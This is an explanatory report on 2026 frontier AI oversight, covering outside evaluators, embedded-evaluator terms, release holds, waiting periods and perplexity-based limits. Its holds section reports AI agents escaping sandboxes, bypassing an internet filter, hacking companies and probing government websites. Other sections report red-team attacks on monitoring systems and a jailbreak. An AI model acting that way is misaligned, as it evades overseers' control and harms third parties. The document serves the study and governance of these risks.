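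Other industries already do something similar. An aviation organisation must apply to amend its approval if its activities change so that it no longer meets the requirements. Companies with information security certificates must keep their controls working and correct weaknesses. But these organisations usually change more slowly than an AI model, and their auditors have more experience judging which changes matter.

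There is no agreement on what should trigger re-certification of a frontier model. If every launch triggered a three-week review, a company that released models as often as Anthropic did in the second half of 2026 would have its company-wide certificate under review 82% of the time, and customers would soon learn to ignore the "under review" flag. But if only a large rise in capability triggered one, a company could weaken a safeguard without changing its benchmark scores and keep its certificate.

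A single threshold for retesting a certified model seems unlikely to work. A change to a biology filter could trigger a new test of that filter, while a more capable model would need a broader review. These rules could still miss a small update that changes behaviour nobody thought to list as a condition. For example, a certificate for GPT-4o with no condition on flattery would have remained valid after the April 2025 update made the model more flattering to users.

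### How long testers have before a release

METR's summary of a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is dated 26 June 2026. Its summary for Claude Opus 5.5 is dated 22 September, the day Anthropic launched the model, so the public could read an outside view from the start. The dates do not show how many days METR had access to either model.

It is equally hard to establish how long government testers had. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test some models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding problems that developers then fixed. But they also note that evaluators generally work under confidential contracts and that system cards often omit the methods. Without published start and end dates, outsiders cannot tell whether testers who found no problems searched for a month or a few days.

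METR does give the length of two narrower projects. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents, and METR published the results on 26 March. In October it published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee carried out. Both projects found new vulnerabilities, although each was about a week shorter than the EU code of practice suggests for most model evaluations.

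Reviews of a company's written case for safety have taken longer. Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026, and METR published reviews of two of its sections on 20 October and 5 November. Counting from 31 August, the reviews took at least 50 and 66 days, which is longer than a typical model leads the industry.

In an earlier review in May, METR assessed the section on the risks of automating AI research in Anthropic's February report. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) already lagged behind Anthropic's models, since it applies only to Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models and explicitly excludes the newer Claude Mythos Preview. Its criticisms are still useful. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly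 speed up research before it could fully automate it. By autumn, METR had evidence that this was happening.

METR has also tried reviewing several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and read the models' reasoning for a joint report on AI agents that might deliberately cause harm inside a company, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Each company could decide which of its confidential evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control. The report covered February and March 2026 and appeared on 19 May, 49 days after that period ended.

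### METR's autumn review of Anthropic

In its longest published review at a single company in 2026, METR examined how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much of that speed came from AI itself. Faster progress leaves less time for safety review of each model. Over 11 weeks, METR conducted about 15 staff interviews and had access to computing records, internal surveys and test scores for unreleased models. The blogger thezvi quotes much of the report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

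METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

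METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but considered that share very uncertain. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

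The headline figure could also be too high or too low. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no convincing evidence of a major obstacle to further progress within 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the review.

Inside access let METR count models that a review of public products would have missed. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times in its system card for Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure was higher because it included these unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, three of them finished training in July, August–September and September–October, so at least one finished during the review.

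The public can check much less of this than METR could. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. That concern is reasonable, but because of the cuts, readers have to trust METR on the points that matter most. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "more than we consider ideal".

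METR was able to publish its finding that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR also thought that Anthropic had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood under that policy. METR's finding put pressure on Anthropic, but the company still had to decide how to respond.

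### Embedded evaluators: the promise and the terms

McCandlish stressed that this review was separate from Anthropic's embedded evaluators. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised such a scheme on 12 September 2026 and said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise and spoke of "employee-like access".

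The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over what evaluators published as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

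Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October, 33 days after the promise. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

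Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for evaluators, and so far only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information than those in the lowest and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the lowest tier do narrow studies and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing one chapter of the August risk report.

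OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table draws on thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Assessor | Task | Length | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against OpenAI, and would its safeguards notice? | Four months | OpenAI selects the staff whom Apollo can speak to |
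| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not announced | One training run; a second assessment still needs an agreed scope |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not announced | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

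### Did the companies keep the promise?

Many safety researchers thought that OpenAI had not given outside assessors enough access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. She told NPR, in a report carried by Boise State Public Radio as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that conversations with staff "help you find your blind spots". Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objected that OpenAI also often approves the members of the research teams.

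Apollo's terms show why access to staff matters. An engineer might tell Apollo, for example, that colleagues let a risky test continue after an alert. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

According to thezvi, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also saw the scheme as a retreat from Altman's commitment. They argued that the company could easily keep things hidden. The stated reason for their dismissal was improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration. Fair or not, the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to assessors. The blogger adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main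 job.

OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, called the access deep and said it covered the tools and models most important for testing key safety claims.

These studies are useful, but the assessors did not have the employee-like access Altman promised. They worked on short projects with approved contacts and no access to internal messages. METR's position at Anthropic comes much closer, although an employee who studied risk might well need to know the model's architecture. By the January proposal's standards, METR's arrangement exceeds AAL-1 but falls short of AAL-3, which lets an auditor examine anything.

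### What standing access can speed up

Delegation lets reviewers work in parallel. SecureBio can review the biology chapter of Anthropic's risk report while METR reviews the sections on misalignment and automated research, so the whole review takes only as long as its slowest part.

Standing access also removes the delay before work begins. An evaluator who already has a laptop, an account and a desk can read the records of a training run while the run is still in progress. The Hugging Face investigators, by contrast, had to make return visits to get missing records.

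A standing agreement also saves time because the parties don't have to negotiate for each release. Anthropic and METR took more than a month to announce their terms, but those terms can cover the next model without a new contract. OpenAI's scheme saves less time because each engagement begins with an agreed scope. Transluce's six-week engagement would end before the new year, and Apollo's four-month engagement would end in March 2027. If an important model appeared after that, OpenAI and an evaluator would have to agree on new terms before work could begin.

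### Why new tests still take time

More access doesn't give an evaluator better tests. METR's time horizon, for example, is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. To estimate it, METR needs plenty of both shorter and longer tasks, including some the model usually fails.

In January 2026, METR added longer tasks to its task set and removed flawed ones, according to *METR Time Horizons*. By May, the new set was already too easy. METR put the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the set would take a person that long.

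Five tasks are too few to measure a model's capability precisely. A model with an even chance of completing each task would complete four or more about 19% of the time, so it could easily look much more capable than it is. Running more copies of the model doesn't solve this, because it only gives a more precise measure of performance on the same five tasks.

METR could write longer tasks, but these also take people a long time to complete. If it timed three people on each of 50 tasks, and each task took 40 hours, the attempts would require 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. People could work in parallel, but each attempt would still take a working week, and somebody would first have to build the tasks and check them for shortcuts and faulty scoring.

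The new tasks might not stay useful for long either. METR suggested in its original report that time horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024. If they double every four months, tasks four times as long would keep the test useful for another eight months.

In its review of Anthropic, METR avoided this problem by relying on the company's own index. That saved time, but the main measurement then depended on tests Anthropic had chosen, which favour tasks that are easy to check. The three-week attacks on monitoring systems didn't need a large set of tasks, because skilled people could look for weaknesses as they went. Such a search can find a serious fault quickly, but it can't show how a model compares with its predecessor.

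### Who chooses the auditors, and who pays

Outside evaluators are more independent of AI companies than the Boeing employees who checked the 737 MAX for the FAA were of Boeing, but they still depend on the companies they evaluate. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and control their access, so an organisation that wants to return next year has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

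METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and let it use their models for free, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Donors committed about $71 million to METR in the six months to August 2026. Not taking payment from the companies removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on them for access.

Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator, Faculty, is in a weaker position. Faculty is the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for its work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that funding standards are not settled,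 and it has discussed trials with non-profits that would fund their own work.

Brundage and colleagues want stricter rules under which an auditor's fee does not depend on the result, lead auditors own no shares in the company, and no single client provides a large part of an auditor's income. Other industries often set that limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees. Brundage and colleagues concede that this limit may be hard to apply when there are so few frontier developers to audit. They call for progress by the end of 2026 towards ways of paying auditors that do not rely on the companies being audited, and for a public body to oversee the auditors.

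The proposal's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of the four organisations OpenAI later chose. They know the work well, but their organisations stand to gain from greater demand for it.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs commented in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expected METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to regulators placing examiners in large banks, but Krell noted that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established practice.

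The shortage is worse than the six names suggest, because the same organisation is in demand at several companies. In 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, tested models before release, helped investigate the Hugging Face attack and agreed to assess OpenAI's largest training run. The companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one of them from working at another at the same time, which would protect trade secrets but require more evaluators.

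The January proposal would let more people work on audits. A lead auditor would be responsible for the whole audit and hire specialists from security companies, accounting firms or universities. Former employees of AI companies could work on narrow technical questions even if they had left too recently to lead an audit. This would bring in more skills, but each extra firm with access to confidential systems is another target for attackers. METR disclosed in August that someone had stolen one of its access keys to public models, though it believes no sensitive information was exposed.

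In an essay on 30 November, Amodei called for legally required testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations, and for embedded evaluators with employee-like access, according to an Associated Press report on the website of the television station WPXI. thezvi supports the idea but doubts that testing and auditing will have "teeth". The terms Anthropic announced for METR cover what METR's staff can see and publish, but don't give METR the power to delay a release.

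## Holds and waiting periods for frontier models in 2026

Only a developer or a government can stop the training, release or use of a frontier model. The US government forced Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026, and from August OpenAI and Anthropic halted or postponed some of their own training and releases. Most of these stops were holds, which last until the developer meets a condition. Anthropic also adopted a waiting period, a fixed minimum time before it uses a new model for a particular purpose.

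### June: the government suspends two models

On 12 June, three days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed in service.

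Officials gave no details of their concern in the directive. Anthropic gathered that someone had shown them a jailbreak for Fable 5, and *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies the source as Amazon. According to Anthropic, the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company argued that almost nobody could release a new model if the government treated every such finding this way.

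The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after switching it off. Some organisations with government approval had regained access to Mythos 5 the week before. Anthropic had meanwhile added safeguards against cyber misuse, as MeriTalk reports. It had also promised to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and to disclose any malicious use of Fable or Mythos. Cybersecurity News (2026) adds that the department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

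The government acted fast, but it didn't tell Anthropic at the start what would end the suspension, so Anthropic had to find out by negotiating. By contrast, when the FAA grounded some Boeing 737-9s in January 2024, airlines knew they had to inspect the door plugs. The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the US had used export controls in this way. LawAI, a group that works on AI law, criticised the government for using legal powers not designed for frontier AI and for not giving the company due process. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases but wants Congress to set out a transparent procedure for using it.

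The White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. This was a staged release, in which a chosen group gets a model before the public does. OpenAI objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default". Anthropic had earlier voluntarily staged the release of Mythos, starting with partners who would use it to secure important software.

President Donald Trump also signed an executive order in June that invites developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Thirty days is longer than the average gap between Anthropic's launches in the second half of the year, so a company that released models at that pace and submitted all of them would usually have at least one under review.

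### August and September: OpenAI stops its own training

OpenAI's August hold followed its agents' intrusion at Hugging Face. On 18 August the company announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that it used the time to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned training run was still on hold that day. The run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* (2026).

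OpenAI paused again a month later. On 20 September, an agent in a training run bypassed a filter meant to keep it off the internet and asked an outside chatbot a question. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had announced a pause on all other training and testing of its most capable models, and on running them with tools. The Press Trust of India reported this sequence in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), while the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI gave no end date but said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

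News broke on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers and to the model's unauthorised behaviour. The model had done worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). OpenAI made the decision on the eve of its annual developer conference, when a new model would have been especially welcome. At least in this case, it acted more cautiously than in April 2025, when it released the flattering GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease.

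### November: Anthropic delays training and release

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced three company measures alongside proposals for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the measures first steps towards following his proposed rules voluntarily.

Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January. Smaller research projects continue in the meantime, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

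Anthropic is using the time mostly for security and staffing. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Dozens of technical staff have moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others are following. Before using a major algorithmic advance in training, Anthropic now also checks whether it would make a model less safe or harder to monitor.

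Anthropic is also holding back the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting and preventing misuse. The hold's scope is a little unclear. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes it as covering new advanced models in general, while Business Today says it covers "some" of them. The hold does not include Fable 5.2, which came out three weeks earlier.

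Anthropic has a 14-day waiting period that starts when it finishes training a model that "advances the frontier" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). During that period, Anthropic will not use the model in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security work can begin as soon as the company approves the model for internal use. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei describes the rule as experimental.

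| What stopped in 2026 | Imposed and judged by | Length | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All customer access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and use by foreign staff | US Commerce Department | 19 days for Fable 5 | New safeguards and promises to the government |
| Reinforcement learning on models OpenAI meant to release | OpenAI | Two weeks in August | Hardened research environments and wider monitoring |
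| OpenAI's largest planned training run | OpenAI | Until 28 August | OpenAI's own safety standards |
| Training, testing and tool use of OpenAI's most capable models | OpenAI | From late September, with no end date set | Confidence in additional safeguards |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Indefinite | No condition reported |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next frontier model | Anthropic | At least six weeks, to January | Satisfaction with security and alignment |
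| General release of Anthropic's new frontier models | Anthropic | Open-ended | Better detection and prevention of misuse |
| Use of a new Anthropic model to make later ones more capable | Anthropic | 14 days per model | Time alone |

In every row, whoever imposed the stop also decides when it ends. Most of the companies' conditions depend on the company's own confidence or satisfaction, which an outsider can't test. METR's staff at Anthropic could test a condition such as "no escapes in 1,800 sandbox scenarios" by running the scenarios themselves, and could then report the result.

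### Why holding back a release is not enough

Delaying a release keeps a model away from customers who might misuse it, but the model still runs on the company's own computers, where several of the year's worst incidents began. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Google disclosed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May during a test of its hacking skills. Meta's Muse got onto the internet during testing because of a configuration error and hacked another company.

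A finished model can also be stolen, even before its release, and a thief who copies the weights gets the model without its safeguards. Postponing the launch doesn't protect against this, but postponing pretraining gives some protection because the company can secure its computers before the weights exist.

Using a new model for AI research carries a further risk. If the model helps design its successor, a hidden fault in it could affect that successor, and the work could move too fast for people to follow. A company could delay a model's public release for months while using it daily for this research. Anthropic's 14-day rule is aimed at this use, as is the longer wait that Amodei wants written into law.

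Companies' own policies already cover some of these risks. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) divides dangerous capabilities into two levels. At the "High" level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a model, and at the "Critical" level it must also have them during development.

Testers have to run a model to study it, so a developer can't stop all internal use and keep studying the model. OpenAI's September pause covered testing as well as training, so during the pause nobody could learn much more about how those models behaved when running. Anthropic avoids this problem by exempting safety work, but someone has to police the exemption. Engineers who build better training environments may make a model both safer and more capable, and they will have a good reason to call the work safety research.

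### Amodei's legal waiting period

Amodei's proposals became stricter during 2026. In June, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he proposed independent testing of frontier models and an agency that could block or withdraw dangerous ones, citing the FAA as an example. By November he also wanted to require companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Regulators would be able to block either step.

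He also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve future ones. The wait would allow more time for safety testing and better security, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). A qualified agency could extend it, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running out of control. The chain reaction in his analogy is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models with little or no human involvement.

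For a rough estimate of how much such a wait would slow a company down, suppose it needs 76.5 days to build a new model with help from its latest one, which is the average gap between releases in Anthropic's Fable and Mythos line. Suppose also that the work would go half as fast with the previous model. During a 14-day wait, the team would use the previous model and get seven days' worth of work done, so the wait would delay the new model by seven days, or 9%. A 60-day wait would add 30 days, and a 90-day wait would add 45 days, or 59%.

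If the latest model speeds up the work by only 10%, a 90-day wait sets the work back by about eight days. The setback is therefore largest after a big advance in capability, when there is most reason to study the new model before using it. A fixed delay to every release would not vary with the size of the advance.

A fixed wait is also easy to apply, because everyone knows when it ends and nobody has to agree on whether a model is safe enough. But it ends on the same day even if testers are still arguing about something alarming. A hold lasts until someone fixes the problem, which may take far longer than expected. Boeing thought it could correct the 737 MAX's software in about six weeks, but the aircraft was grounded for 20 months. Amodei's plan combines the two by setting a minimum wait and letting an agency extend it. Anthropic's pretraining delay works the same way, except that Anthropic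 itself decides whether to extend it.

### What reviewers could do in 14, 60 or 90 days

Fourteen days is enough to rerun automated tests and read some of the results, but too short for the outside studies that METR and others did in 2026. The attacks on Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring systems took three weeks each, and METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took 85 days. Fourteen days is also half the minimum that the EU's code of practice suggests for most model evaluations.

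A 60-day wait could fit a three-week attack and leave more than five weeks to repair whatever it exposed and test again. A 90-day wait would have covered METR's study and left Anthropic five days to respond. Both estimates assume that testers get access on the first day. If they first spend a month negotiating terms, as METR and Anthropic did in the autumn, they lose half of a 60-day wait.

Waiting time is less useful for inventing new tests, because testers can do much of that before the model exists. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that a company could in principle run. For example, a model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless laboratory task as difficult as making a biological weapon. Recruiting the amateurs and preparing the laboratory could easily take longer than 90 days, so a company that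 began only when training ended would probably waste most of the wait.

A hold suits repairs better than a fixed waiting period does. OpenAI stopped for two weeks in August to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring, then had to stop again in September when an agent got past a filter. Either the August work missed that weakness or two weeks was too short to fix it.

A waiting period can end without anyone accountable making a decision. With GPT-6.1 Astra, people at OpenAI had test results and had to choose whether to release the model. Under Anthropic's rule as Amodei describes it, the 14 days run out, and no named person has to sign a statement that the model is fit for use in research. Requiring that statement would take almost no effort and would give evaluators someone to question if the model later turned out to be unsafe.

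### Pachocki's shared limit

Eight days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed tying the pace of development to a measurement instead of a calendar. In September he had already written that "Scaling AI systems has to be constrained by our confidence in safety," according to Business Today's *No one is prepared for the consequences*. In the November post, "Perplexity and Intelligence", he asks developers to agree on a capability level that none of them will exceed until they can understand and monitor their models better. His example of a sufficient improvement is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought.

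In 2024, Karnofsky called promises of this kind "if-then commitments." If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company must have certain protections in place or delay. Companies had mostly used specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons, as the trigger. Pachocki also wants a general measure, because he thinks that new abilities appear as models get better at prediction and that nobody can reliably foresee which ones.

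Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text. To calculate it, researchers take a text of *N* tokens unseen in training and record the probability *p* that the model gave to each actual next token. The log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over all *N* tokens, and perplexity is *e* raised to that number. Lower values mean better predictions. The table converts the figures in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the right token. This assumes that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

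| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI saw or expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful chain-of-thought reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Further abilities, not yet known |

All the figures come from one fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code. The last row is an extrapolation, and Exame stresses that it is not the limit Pachocki wants. He has not named a limit or a date.

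The proposal has one clear advantage over the wait, which is that a developer can measure perplexity repeatedly during pretraining and stop when it approaches the limit. A waiting period starts only after training, when the company already has a powerful model that someone could steal or misuse.

Pachocki himself lists serious weaknesses in the measure. Mint's *Explained* quotes his admission that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without improving its perplexity. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still produce a much more dangerous model by using its computing budget for reinforcement learning. This is presumably why his proposal includes "other measurements". Developers also train and test on different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Microsoft's AI chief raised the same objection, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity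 Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. A common test set would help, but companies could train on it unless it were kept secret from them.

The limit is also hard to set. If nobody can predict which abilities appear at 0.70, there is no basis for calling 0.71 safe and 0.69 unsafe. The argument supports stopping somewhere until monitoring improves, but any particular number would be a compromise.

The condition for going further is just as vague so far. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that Reuters noted Pachocki had not said what the milestone would be, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the idea. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no sign that any other developer had agreed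 to it.

### Rivals and China

A company that stops alone may fall behind. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was delaying its pretraining. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A law would largely solve this problem within the United States by making everyone wait.

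The delay would not bind Chinese developers. Trump has cited the danger of China catching up as an argument for lighter rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei puts the American lead at six to 12 months. If Chinese companies kept up their pace, a full 90-day delay would use up a quarter to a half of that lead, and a second delay would use up more.

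Amodei's answer is to slow China down as well. He wants Congress to pass three bills that tighten controls on chips and chip-making equipment, and to end remote access to data centres from China. He also wants companies to protect their weights better and prevent distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. thezvi agrees and thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does. This part of the case depends on the controls working and taking effect before the waits become much of a disadvantage.

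A delay's effect on the race also depends on how the developer uses the time. Anthropic is using its six-week delay partly to make its weights harder to steal. If a Chinese group copied the weights of the best American model, the United States would immediately lose its lead, so time spent preventing theft helps protect that lead.

### Large companies and the loss of benefits

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argued that large laboratories with many lawyers would end up writing the rules and shutting others out. He also objected that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Anthropic's own complaints about the June directive give this objection some support.

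The rules Anthropic published in June would exempt start-ups, because they would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The waiting period would also fall hardest on the developer with the best new model, usually a large company. A firm that had just crossed the thresholds might still struggle, because it would have the same duties as larger companies but far fewer staff.

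Charlie Bullock of LawAI distrusted the proposals for a different reason. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes him as saying that the one federal bill Anthropic had supported did none of the sensible things in Amodei's essay. That bill, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if it threatened imminent catastrophe. Amodei's essay instead asks for a federal minimum that states can exceed, with companies still liable for harm even if they comply. Bullock said he would change his mind if Anthropic put real effort into a strong bill.

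Delays also keep useful tools from people. Ted Sanders, who works at OpenAI, opposes a general pause partly for this reason. He also warns of a "compute overhang", in which computing power would accumulate during a pause and allow a sudden jump when it ended. He would support a ban on dangerous superintelligence before anyone builds it.

Both objections are much stronger against a pause of several years than against a wait of 60 or 90 days. Customers keep the models they have, and a company can use its computers for other work while it waits. Customers do lose something when Anthropic withholds a finished model, and in June they lost a model that was already in service, over a flaw that may have been minor.

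### Delays that outsiders cannot check

The public could see that Fable 5 was unavailable in June, but it can't check whether Anthropic would have been ready to start pretraining in November. The company might have needed the extra weeks anyway, because of late chips or a faulty dataset. There is no evidence of this, but the public has only Amodei's word that the delay was for safety. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day he announced the delay, according to WPXI. Investors evidently didn't expect it to cost the company much, although other news may have affected the price.

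The 14-day rule would be hard to check even if the company meant to follow it. An outsider would need to know when training finished, which model each research team was using and whether a given project counted as safety work. METR's employees at Anthropic may be able to find this out because they have roughly the same access as its risk staff. If competitors adopted a similar rule without embedded evaluators, outsiders would have to trust them much more.

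### Delays that may be too short

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety non-profit CivAI, thinks the proposed waits are too short to stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating". Arithmetic supports him. If every model must wait before it helps to build the next, a 14-day rule still permits up to 26 generations a year, a 60-day rule six and a 90-day rule four. Training time would lower these numbers, but Anthropic's Fable and Mythos line was advancing by fewer than five generations a year. A 60-day wait would therefore prevent dozens of generations in a year but still allow a faster pace in 2027 than in 2026. That could change if the agency used its power to extend the wait often enough.

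Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until federal rules exist. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build the technology first, its benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. thezvi asks him whether he would want a pause if every country joined it. If he would, his disagreement with Sanders and Casar is mostly about what other countries would do.

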